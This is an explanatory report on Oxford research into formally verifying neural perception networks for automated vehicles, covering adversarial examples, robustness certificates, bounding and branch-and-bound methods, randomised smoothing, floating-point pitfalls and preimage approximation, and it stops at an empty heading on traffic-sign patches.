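# Formal verification of neural perception for autonomous vehicles at Oxford

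## What did the Oxford programmes set out to verify?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. Engineers have applied it for decades to processor designs and to software whose failure would have serious consequences. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to extend it to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often millions of them, that training adjusts to fit examples. Automated vehicles depend on these networks for perception. The networks turn data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby cars, people, signs and lights.

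At the University of Oxford, this work developed around Marta Kwiatkowska, a computer scientist known for model checking, in which a program automatically checks whether a system meets a stated requirement. Its two research programmes were Mobile Autonomy, a robotics grant that began in 2015, and FUN2MODEL, a European project on deep learning and decision making that began in 2019. Neither was solely about vehicle perception, and their verification goals were much broader than what the group later proved in its papers on cameras and lidar.

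### From the sensor to the brakes

When a car approaches a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb, its camera produces a frame, which is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Its lidar produces a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points where the laser pulses hit something. Some of those points lie on the pedestrian, usually only on the side facing the car.

Detection comes first, and neural networks do nearly all of it. One network takes the frame and outputs boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Another does the same for the point cloud. Lidar networks differ in how they take in their data. *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2019) examines PointNet, which processes the raw points, and VoxNet, which divides space into small cubes and uses the probability that each one is occupied.

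Tracking links detections across successive frames and estimates each object's speed and direction. Engineers usually write this step as a conventional algorithm that predicts an object's next position and corrects the prediction with the next measurement, so a good tracker can keep following the pedestrian through a frame in which the detector missed her. Sensor fusion combines camera, lidar and other readings into one estimate of the surroundings. In some designs a conventional program merges two finished lists of objects; in others a neural network takes in both data streams before detection, so the order of the steps varies from car to car. Planning software then predicts where the pedestrian will go, often with another network, and chooses a path and a speed. Planners may be hand-written search and optimisation programs, learned, or a mixture. The last step, converting the required deceleration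 into brake pressure, is ordinary control engineering.

Other designs drop this division. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, studied controllers in which a single network covers every step from sensor to actuation. In their simulator, the network took one small camera image and returned a steering angle. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, considered both designs and argued that in either one the safety of a decision reduces to the correct behaviour of a learned component. This overstates the component's role, because a correct "pedestrian" label does not by itself stop the car and a tracker may compensate for a wrong one. But it explains why the Oxford papers focus on one network, and often on one input to it.

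### High accuracy, fragile decisions

A public competition illustrates the problem. Nexar, a dashboard-camera company, released more than eighteen thousand street images labelled green, red or null (no traffic light in view) and challenged researchers to train networks on them. The winning network was more than 90% accurate. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, then searched for small changes to 1,000 images that would alter its answers. Each image consists of 37,632 numbers (112 by 112 pixels, with three colour values each). Changing an average of 4.85 of those numbers changed the network's answer, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per image.

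In a second run, they targeted the most dangerous error, a false "green". They excluded the images the network already classified as green and looked for changes that would make it answer "green" on the remaining 500. They succeeded on all 500, altering an average of 3.23 numbers per image, or roughly one pixel. A person can still read the altered pictures easily. The network was a competition entry rather than a product, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a camera on the road would ever produce these exact pixels. Still, the accuracy score did not show that such small changes could cause a potentially lethal error in every one of these images.

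Accuracy is an average over a sample, so it can hide errors on rare images. The traditional measure, risk, is the probability of a misclassification, weighted by how often each kind of image occurs, and an image that almost never turns up contributes almost nothing to it. Huang and colleagues asked instead whether, for a given image x and distance d, the network assigns the same class to every image y within distance d of x. In symbols, f(y) = f(x) whenever ‖y − x‖ ≤ d, where f is the network's classification and the double bars stand for whichever measure of distance the user has chosen. The images y make up the perturbation set, the altered inputs that the claim covers.

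Huang and colleagues verify that a network's answer is consistent, rather than correct, because they argue that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense. An engineer can write a formula for what anti-lock brakes must do, but nobody can write one that picks out exactly the pictures that contain a pedestrian, since the only standard is what a human would say. The researchers therefore assume a region around an image in which a human would see no difference, and require the network's answer to stay constant there. If the network labels a pedestrian in the original image a plant, a valid proof may show that it also labels her a plant in every altered version.

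### Searching for failures and proving their absence

Testing means running a network on a finite number of inputs and recording how it does. Attack search is a form of testing in which an algorithm searches for an input that makes the network fail, as in the traffic-light experiment. Random testing and attack search can give very different results for the same network. Wicker and Kwiatkowska trained PointNet to classify point clouds of cars, trucks and other objects taken from a real vehicle's lidar recordings. Deleting a quarter of the points at random lowered its accuracy from 73.0% to 72.5%. When their algorithm chose which quarter to delete, accuracy fell to 49.5%.

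A successful attack shows that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed one shows very little, since a cleverer or longer search might have succeeded. Verification proves or refutes a claim about every input in the perturbation set. Wicker and Kwiatkowska similarly say that a verification algorithm guarantees either that the adversarial example it finds (an altered input that the network gets wrong) is the smallest possible, or that none exists, whereas a heuristic search guarantees neither.

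The same software can work as a verification method or only as an attack search, depending on whether it runs to the end. Wicker and Kwiatkowska present their lidar algorithm as a verification method because a complete run would try every relevant order of deletions. But an object with 2,048 points has 2^2048 − 1 possible deletions, and in the experiments on standard benchmark objects they stopped the algorithm after two or five seconds. Those runs were attack searches, which showed that networks fail but could not have shown that one is safe. The traffic-light method's guarantee also depends on a complete search, in this case of a tree of possible pixel changes. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska put the size of that tree at roughly 50,000^100 for the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection.

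In this literature, certification means computing a robustness certificate, which is a proof that a network's output stays the same, or within stated bounds, for every input in a stated set. Regulators use the same word for the official approval of a product, which a robustness certificate does not confer.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a network was trained or tested and those in which it is used. For example, Michelmore and colleagues trained their simulated driver only in "clear noon" weather, then changed the weather and the location. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

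### Mobile Autonomy: the promise and the papers

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, supported Mobile Autonomy under the reference EP/M019918/1. Paul Newman of Engineering Science led it, with Ingmar Posner from the same department and Niki Trigoni and Kwiatkowska from Computer Science. The investigators' announcement, Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mobile Autonomy*, limits the programme to ground robots, with uses including warehouses, farms, space exploration and personal transport. It ties each line of work to a physical machine and gives a self-driving car as the example.

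Verification had its own theme, Safety, Trust and Integrity. According to the University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant* page, the theme would develop a model-based framework to guarantee that the robots meet their design objectives, from safety and trust to energy efficiency. "Model-based" means that engineers first describe the system mathematically, for instance as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and then check whether the description meets the requirements. The requirements were to be quantitative, such as a maximum probability of collision. The final aim was embedded software that is correct by construction, meaning that a tool would generate the code from the specification in a way that guarantees the code satisfies it.

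The neural-network papers that followed look like a change of subject. The theme's description does not mention neural networks. Correct-by-construction software is generated from a specification, whereas Huang and colleagues take a trained network that has no specification and check whether one of its decisions is stable. Their tool, DLV, can return misclassified images for retraining the network, but it generates no controller, and its guarantee covers only one image at a time. The papers keep the original plan's aim of proving things automatically, but apply it to the component that the older methods could help with least.

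None of the three publications on the theme's own page is about verification. Two are about estimating a robot's motion from its camera, and the third is about predicting how soft objects deform. Other publications, however, link verification work to the grant. Huang and colleagues acknowledge its support, and Wicker and Kwiatkowska acknowledge partial support for the lidar study. In *Are we safe in self-driving cars?*, an article from winter 2017, Kwiatkowska writes that, with support from the grant, she is developing techniques to prove automatically that no adversarial examples exist in the neighbourhood of an image. She adds that verification still had to scale to large images, that developers needed ways to repair a network after a flaw was found, and that networks that keep learning in use would need monitoring at run time, because a proof at design time cannot cover what they learn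 later.

### FUN2MODEL

The European Research Council funded the second programme, FUN2MODEL, through an Advanced Grant to Kwiatkowska. The University of Oxford's *From FUNction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning* page dates it from 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2025, and the university's *Projects* page lists its funding as £2.4m. The earlier EPSRC award was £5m, according to The Engineer's *UK research aims for pervasive mobile robotics*.

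The full title contains the argument. A "function-based" system learns associations between inputs and outputs, as an image classifier does. The official summary, CORDIS's *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents*, observes that work on robustness had so far stayed with simple properties of such systems, and that an autonomous agent also needs inference, control and coordination with others. The project would therefore build models of whole agents, of which perception is one part. Its periodic report for October 2022 to March 2024, CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, lists four objectives:

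1. Automated techniques, based on probability, to guarantee the safety, robustness and fairness of complex decisions that rest on machine learning.
2. A framework that uses game theory to model autonomous agents with beliefs and goals, and their coordination.
3. A compositional framework for quantitative reasoning about systems of such agents, so that results about parts can yield results about the whole.
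4. Software that implements these techniques, and case studies that evaluate them for safety, trust, accountability and fairness.

Driving is more a motivation for this work than its subject. The report cites Uber's fatal accident among well-known failures of deep learning and illustrates adversarial examples with a traffic sign, but none of the four objectives mentions driving. Several results are still relevant to it. Under the first objective, the team developed robustness guarantees for ordinary neural networks and for Bayesian ones, whose weights have a probability distribution so that their predictions include a measure of uncertainty. It also found ways to approximate a preimage, the set of all inputs that a network maps to a given set of outputs. The team extended its game models to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network, which comes closer to the system-level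 work promised in 2015 than the single-image proofs did. The publication list on CORDIS also includes papers on causal inference, language processing and program repair.

### Other Oxford groups, and the grant that came next

The vehicles belonged to Newman and Posner's Oxford Robotics Institute, which grew out of the Mobile Robotics Group. The group says that in 2014 it operated the first autonomous vehicle on UK public roads. In Engineering Science, Philip Torr and M. Pawan Kumar worked with colleagues on general verification algorithms, in particular branch and bound, which splits a verification problem into cases and bounds each one until the claim is proved or refuted. Yarin Gal's group in Computer Science studies how to measure a network's uncertainty. Gal and Kwiatkowska are both co-authors of the end-to-end driving study by Michelmore and colleagues, but the 2019 preprint states that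 no organisation supported the work, so it does not count as part of either programme.

A further EPSRC programme grant in robotics followed. Scan Computers' *OXFORD ROBOTICS INSTITUTE TO LEAD FIVE YEAR INVESTIGATION* (2020), a partner company's press notice, dates the announcement to December of that year. Posner leads the programme, and the team listed in Oxford Robotics Institute's *From Sensing to Collaboration* includes Newman but not Kwiatkowska. The programme emphasises versatile robots that work alongside people in settings such as social care, manufacturing and farming. Embodied Intelligence's *Research Themes* lists six themes (Sense, Act, Interpret, Navigate, Coordinate and Collaborate), none of them devoted to verification, whether of perception networks or anything else. Formal methods do appear on the programme's website, in an overview by Lacerda, Gautier and colleagues, *Decision-making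 under uncertainty for multi-robot systems*, but the guarantees there concern how robots and teams of robots perform when the outcome and timing of their actions are uncertain.

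## What does a robustness certificate prove, and how is it computed?

A classification network computes a score for every class and answers with the class that scores highest. Let c be its answer for an input x, and let f_c and f_j be the scores of c and of some other class j. For a norm ball, the set of all inputs x′ within a fixed distance ε of x, the robustness condition given earlier becomes:

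f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every class j other than c.

The margin at x′ is the gap between the score of c and the best score among the other classes. A certificate therefore proves that the margin stays positive throughout the ball. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls the largest ε for which the network's answer stays the same the maximal safe radius of x. An attack that changes the class at distance 0.3 shows that this radius is below 0.3, and a certificate at 0.2 shows that it is at least 0.2. Finding the exact radius usually takes too much computation, so researchers work with such bounds.

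### Distance in pixels

The norm determines which changes count as small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, each of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file is 1/255. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ ball of radius 2/255 lets every value in the picture move by up to two steps at once. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some papers also use L0, which counts how many values changed, by whatever amount. The traffic-light attack described earlier used this measure.

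In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an L2 radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Shifting all 37,632 numbers of a traffic-light image by two steps, which a viewer would hardly notice, gives an L2 distance of about 1.5. This shift is therefore outside the L2 ball of radius 1 but inside the L∞ ball of radius 2/255, and the reverse is true of an image with one value changed by 255 steps. That L∞ ball holds up to 5^37,632 different image files, a number with more than 26,000 digits, which is too many to check by running the network on each one.

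Kwiatkowska and Zhang define robustness using the true label in place of the network's own answer c. This works for test images, which people have already labelled, and gives a useful statistic called certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs, in which one network classified 83.54% of small test photographs correctly but had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at an L∞ radius of 2/255. On the road nobody supplies a label, so a certificate covers only the stability of the network's answer, and a wrong answer can have a large maximal safe radius. Each new frame from a moving car will usually lie outside the previous frame's ball, so it needs its own certificate.

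### The layer-by-layer search

Huang and colleagues turned verification into a search with a finite number of steps. A network passes an image through a series of layers, each computing a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. Their tool, DLV, can start the search from the pixels or from the activations of a hidden layer (one between input and output).

DLV first draws a region around the current activations, in practice a box. It then defines a set of manipulations, each of which adds a fixed step to some activations, subtracts it from others and leaves the rest unchanged. DLV applies manipulations one after another until the activations leave the box. The resulting sequence is called a ladder, and all possible ladders form a tree with the original image at its root. DLV checks whether the class has changed after each manipulation. If it never changes, the decision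 is safe with respect to these manipulations, and the analysis moves one layer deeper.

The new region, mapped back to the previous layer, must cover the old region, and some sequence of new steps must reproduce each old step. Huang and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, safety in the deeper layer implies safety in the shallower one. They find suitable regions and steps with Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. A misclassified point in a hidden layer may not correspond to any real image, so DLV tries to map each such point back to the pixels and discards any it cannot map.

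A finite set of checks can settle a claim about a whole box only if the class cannot change and change back between two neighbouring rungs. Huang and colleagues call a manipulation minimal when no finer step inside it would produce a change of class that checking only its two end points would miss. They prove that a search through the complete tree is conclusive if the ladders cover the region and every manipulation is minimal. For pixels, the natural smallest step is one colour level, and a search in such steps would cover every image in the region that a file can store. Huang and colleagues describe this search as impractical, and add that in hidden layers it is generally intractable to determine whether a set of manipulations is minimal.

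Their smallest experiment shows why this assumption matters. They trained a network to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, then examined the square extending 1.0 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). At the input layer, DLV checked the centre and eight points around it and found no change of class, although the square contained points of the other class. It found one of these points when it searched the first hidden layer in finer steps. If the analysis had stopped at the input layer, it would have declared an unsafe decision safe.

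DLV takes further shortcuts on real images. It considers only the activations furthest from the layer's average, at most 150 out of 21,632 in the experiment on handwritten digits. It divides them into small groups, called features, and treats the groups as independent, which replaces one enormous search with many small ones. It also accepts steps that only approximately reproduce the previous layer's steps, because exact steps were so small that they required an unacceptable amount of computation. On a large photograph classifier, DLV changed the classification of one street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 activations. It reported another street sign safe after considering 20,000 of the layer's 3,211,264 activations, about 0.6%. This result covers only selected directions of change, so it is much weaker than a certificate for a norm ball. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation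 needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of features.

Later authors disagree on how to classify the method. Cohen and colleagues list it among exact methods, which always determine whether a harmful change exists. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) list it among unsound methods, by which they mean algorithms that can refute some false claims but cannot prove true ones. The theorem supports Cohen and colleagues' classification, because it guarantees an exact answer when the manipulations are minimal. Bunel and colleagues' description is more accurate for the runs on photographs, where nobody had established minimality.

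A known limit on how fast the scores can change would extend the guarantee to the points between those tested. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance (L is a Lipschitz constant), the class is guaranteed everywhere within m/L of a point with margin m, and a fine enough grid of such points covers the whole ball. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits this improvement to later papers by Wicker and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe the resulting algorithm as a game in which one player picks a feature of the image and the other alters it, with the aim of finding a misclassified image as close to the original as possible. Tree search then yields upper and lower bounds on the maximal safe radius. The guarantee holds only if L is certain not to be an underestimate, but a needlessly large L requires a finer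 grid and a longer search.

### Bounding the margin

Most current verifiers do not use a grid. They compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, and if that bound is positive, the claim is proved. How they compute it depends on the network's structure. In the most common design, each unit forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to get z, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs h = max(z, 0). Everything else in such a network is linear, so the difficulty comes only from the kink at z = 0.

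A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, which might be the brightness of two pixels. Both equal 0.5 in the original image, and the perturbation set is the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network has two units,

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

and it keeps its class as long as the margin m = 0.35 − h1 − h2 is positive.

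Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound m. It computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Here x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2 both lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Each unit's output therefore lies between 0 and 0.2, and m is at least 0.35 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.05. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be higher. It is higher here, because h1 reaches 0.2 only if x2 is 0.6 and h2 reaches 0.2 only if x2 is 0.4. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't track that both units depend on the same x2.

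Linear relaxation keeps that information by replacing each kink with straight lines. Suppose a unit's sum z lies between l and u. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0, and if l is at least 0, the output is always z, so no approximation is necessary. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is undecided, and its output satisfies

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two endpoints of the bent curve, (l, 0) and (u, u). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) based a verifier on a linear approximation of the whole network built from bounds like this upper line. Kwiatkowska and Zhang present the lower line with an adjustable slope α, which a program can tune to get the best final bound.

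In the example, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2 for both units, so the upper line is h ≤ 0.5z + 0.1. Both outputs enter the margin with a minus sign, which means that a lower bound on m needs the upper line for each:

m ≥ 0.35 − [0.5(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1] − [0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1] = 0.65 − x1.

The two x2 terms cancel. Since x1 is at most 0.6, m is at least 0.05, which proves the claim. In a deep network, a verifier does the same thing layer by layer until it has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. It can then find the minimum of that function over an L∞ ball by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller.

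The method is sound because the lines enclose every value the unit can take, but it is incomplete because they also enclose values it cannot take. At z = 0, for example, the true output is 0 but the upper line is at 0.1. These errors accumulate over many layers until the bound is too loose to prove a true claim. If the example used 0.25 instead of 0.35, linear relaxation would give a lower bound of −0.05, although the true minimum would be 0.05.

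### Branch and bound

When the bound is inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Bunel and colleagues, including Torr and Kumar, showed that several seemingly unrelated verifiers were all forms of branch and bound. They published a first version of the argument in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017).

The method first adds layers to the network that combine its outputs into one number, which is positive exactly when the property holds. In the simplest case, this number is the margin. The algorithm then keeps a list of unsolved problems, which at first contains only the original one. It takes a problem from the list, splits it into parts and computes a lower bound on the number for each part. A part with a positive lower bound cannot contain a counterexample, so the algorithm drops it and puts the remaining parts back on the list. It also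 tests specific inputs, and stops if one gives a negative value, because that input disproves the claim. If the list becomes empty, the claim is proved.

In the example, the natural split is on the sign of each unit's sum. If x1 + x2 − 1 is negative or zero, then h1 is 0, and relaxing h2 alone gives m ≥ 0.15. If x1 + x2 − 1 is positive, h1 equals it exactly, but the relaxation of h2 still limits the bound to 0.05. A second split, on the sign of x1 − x2, removes that relaxation. With both units active, m = 1.35 − 2·x1, and with only h1 active, m = 1.35 − x1 − x2. Both are at least 0.15, and m equals 0.15 at points such as x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.5, so the exact minimum is 0.15.

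The same formulas show how far each method can extend the ball around the original image before its bound reaches zero:

| Method | Lower bound on m at radius 0.1 | Radius at which the bound reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.05 | 0.0875 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 | about 0.117 |
| Splitting on both units | 0.15 | 0.175 |

The network is equally robust in all three rows. A small certified radius may reflect a fragile network or merely a loose method.

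Verifiers differ in how they choose the next case, how they split it and how they bound the parts. *Reluplex* (2017), an influential early solver for ReLU networks, keeps a trial value for every quantity in the network, repairs values that violate a constraint, and splits on a unit only after repairing it too often. Bunel and colleagues point out that its bounds are looser than Ehlers's, because for an undecided unit it requires only that the output not exceed u. In the two-pixel example, this would give a bound of −0.05, no better than interval arithmetic.

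A verifier can also split the range of an input, for instance into x1 below and above 0.5. Bunel and colleagues found this very effective for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs each and are often used to test verifiers. For an image with thousands of inputs, halving the range of one pixel achieves little. Their algorithm therefore quickly estimates how much splitting on each unit would raise the lower bound, and tries the most promising unit first. They report that their new methods speed up verification almost a hundredfold in some cases.

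### Why undecided units are expensive

Two undecided units give up to four cases, thirty give up to about a billion, and a hundred give up to about 10^30. When a solver treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases, the number of calls to the underlying linear solver can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). Good bounds rule out most cases before the algorithm reaches them. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

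Network size alone is a poor guide to how much computation verification takes. Widening the ball widens the range of each sum z, which leaves more units undecided and loosens the relaxation of each one. The same network can therefore be easy to verify at one radius and infeasible at a slightly larger one. Relusplitter, a benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' competition report, isolates the effect of undecided units. It contains networks rewritten to have more undecided units while computing exactly the same function, and these are harder to verify than the originals.

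Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 robustness claims about six networks trained in this way. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It failed to settle 2,994 of the claims within 1,000 seconds each. The failure rate was 14.33% for a wide network trained for an L∞ radius of 2/255 and 1.32% for a network of the same design trained for 8/255. Larger balls are harder to verify on the same network, but these are different networks. Training for the larger radius probably left fewer units undecided, and it also reduced the share of images classified correctly from 85.37% to 57.74%.

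All these methods answer yes or no about a ball chosen in advance; methods such as *PREMAP* (2024) approximate a preimage instead.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid looking inside the network at all. They take any classifier f and build a new one, g, which adds random noise to the image many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independently for every colour value. If f gives the most common class with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB, then g returns the same class for every image within L2 distance

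R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier compatible with these probabilities. With two classes, this classifier's boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary lowers the probability of the original class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. This probability stays above one half while d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(pA), which is the formula for R when pB = 1 − pA. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from the two probabilities alone.

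The argument uses only f's answers, so undecided units don't matter and the network can be very large. Cohen and colleagues certified classifiers on full-resolution ImageNet, which they say no one had done with any other certified defence at the time. At an L2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 49% and ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 3, these fell to 12% and 44%, because a larger radius needs stronger noise, which hides detail the classifier needs.

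No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates it by sampling, which makes the certificate a statistical guarantee. Suppose that f gives the same class on all 1,000 of 1,000 noisy copies. If pA were 0.993 or lower, this would happen less than once in a thousand attempts. The program can therefore use 0.993 as a lower bound for pA and, with σ = 0.5, certify a radius of about 1.23 at 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that this bound is too high and the certificate is invalid, not the share of images in the ball that change class. That risk may be acceptable for a single image, but a camera taking ten frames a second would need 36,000 certificates an hour, and up to 36 of them could be invalid on average.

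The certificate also applies to g, not f, so a car that relied on it would have to run f on many noisy copies of every frame. Bayesian neural networks lead to another kind of probabilistic certificate.

### Rounding errors and software bugs

Apart from the sampling step, the proofs described so far are about real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits and round after every operation. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards leaves 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Two chips that add up the same weighted sum in different orders can therefore compute slightly different scores and, near a class boundary, give different answers.

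Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding error to attack verified networks. For a trained network that a complete verifier had declared robust at certain inputs, they searched efficiently for altered inputs that still changed the class. They also constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. Verifiers also round, and *Reluplex* lists floating-point arithmetic among the details crucial to its performance. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately, or at least allow for the worst error it could cause, both in the network and in the verifier's own calculations.

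Verifying a deployed network requires knowing how it will run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing verifiers have the wrong target because they are sound only for the idealised full-precision network, which differs from the one deployed. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the common file formats for networks do not show the number types and numerical optimisations used in the final system. Engineers could in principle verify the finished code instead, but the general-purpose tools for doing so do not scale well to large networks. A certificate computed from the training file does not establish how the vehicle's processor will round numbers. Any resulting discrepancy is less likely to matter when the margin is large than when it is close to zero.

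The competition organisers met the same problem when judging answers. In earlier years they allowed small numerical violations of the stated conditions, so two programs could both count as correct even if one proved a property and the other "refuted" it with an input slightly outside the permitted set. For 2026 they required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the set. If its output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the program still earned its points, but the organisers did not use the result to mark a competing proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because their reference computation also rounds.

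Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a set of test problems using networks trained to have counterexamples that standard attacks do not find. It exposed bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. In the main part of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 problems and had one answer marked incorrect. NeuralSAT settled 2,637 and had 94 marked incorrect. Agate, which its developer describes as an early work in progress, had 955 marked incorrect. Not all of these incorrect answers are false proofs, since they include claims of a violation that came without a valid counterexample. The counts may also miss some false proofs, because the organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance and a wrong "proved" goes unnoticed unless another program finds a counterexample.

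Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the contest is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much smaller and simpler than a verifier. The checker would catch bugs in the verifier, but it would catch the car's rounding errors only if the proof also described the car's arithmetic.

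## Which camera tasks have been certified?

The Oxford group has computed guarantees for three camera tasks: recognising a traffic sign with a patch over part of it, classifying a short video, and reading a word in a photograph. None involves finding a car or a pedestrian in a road scene. The group's earliest work on driving images, which showed street signs and traffic lights, produced attacks and partial searches rather than certificates.

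### How much of a perturbation set is safe?

A verifier issues an ordinary certificate only if every image in the perturbation set keeps its class. If a single image changes class, the user learns nothing about the others. This is a severe test for a sticker on a traffic sign, because the set contains every pattern the sticker could carry. Preimage methods instead identify which part of the set keeps its class and how large that part is.

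The two-pixel network used earlier to explain linear relaxation shows the difference. Its class is stable up to a radius of 0.175. At radius 0.2, where x1 and x2 each range from 0.3 to 0.7, the class is no longer stable, because the margin m is −0.05 at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.5. But the class changes in only 6.6% of that square, and the other 93.4% is the preimage of the original class within the square.

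Linear relaxation over this larger square gives the lower bound m ≥ 0.45 − x1, so every point with x1 below 0.45 keeps its class. These points fill 37.5% of the square and form an under-approximation, a region that lies entirely inside the preimage. The relaxation also gives the upper bound m ≤ 1.35 − 2·x1, so every point with x1 above 0.675 loses its class. The remaining 93.75% of the square is an over-approximation, which contains the whole preimage and a little more.

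Splitting on a unit improves the under-approximation. Where x1 + x2 − 1 is negative or zero, the first unit outputs 0 and the bound becomes m ≥ 0.15 − 0.5(x1 − x2). Where it is positive, the bound is m ≥ 1.15 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. Together, these bounds guarantee 74% of the square, and splitting on the second unit as well recovers the exact 93.4%. Each guaranteed region is a polytope, a flat-sided shape defined by a short list of linear inequalities.

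PREMAP, a program by Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang, Kwiatkowska and Huan Zhang, automates this procedure for larger networks. It resembles branch and bound. At each step it picks the part of the perturbation set with the largest gap in volume between the preimage and the current approximation, splits that part on an undecided unit, and computes new linear bounds for both halves. A unit deep in the network does not depend linearly on the pixels, so PREMAP uses a linear bound as the dividing line. It tunes the slopes of the relaxation to maximize the volume of the guaranteed region, whereas a standard verifier tunes them to raise the lowest margin. A user can stop the program at any time and keep a valid under-approximation, but stopping early gives a smaller one.

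This works very well for networks with few inputs, but images are harder. *PREMAP* reports that, on a parking controller with two inputs, its method covered 94.5% of the preimage with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds, while an exact method took 3,175 seconds on average. The paper's image experiments use a fully connected network with six layers of 100 units and greyscale handwritten digits, which are 28 by 28 pixels in the standard MNIST collection. At an L∞ radius of 0.06, two polytopes covered the whole preimage, as estimated by sampling, in about three seconds. At 0.09, covering 75% took 563 polytopes and about six minutes. With 784 pixels, increasing the radius from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the perturbation set by about 10^52.

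Tests on the same network gave a first indication of how patch size and position affect coverage. With a 3 by 3 patch at the centre of the digit, whose pixels could take any value from black to white, one polytope covered the whole preimage in 2.6 seconds. With a 4 by 4 patch there, PREMAP covered only 43% after more than eight minutes. In a corner, it covered 86% for a 7 by 7 patch in six seconds, but only 21% when the patch grew by one row. According to the paper, position matters because central pixels influence the output more and so leave more units undecided.

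### Patches on traffic signs

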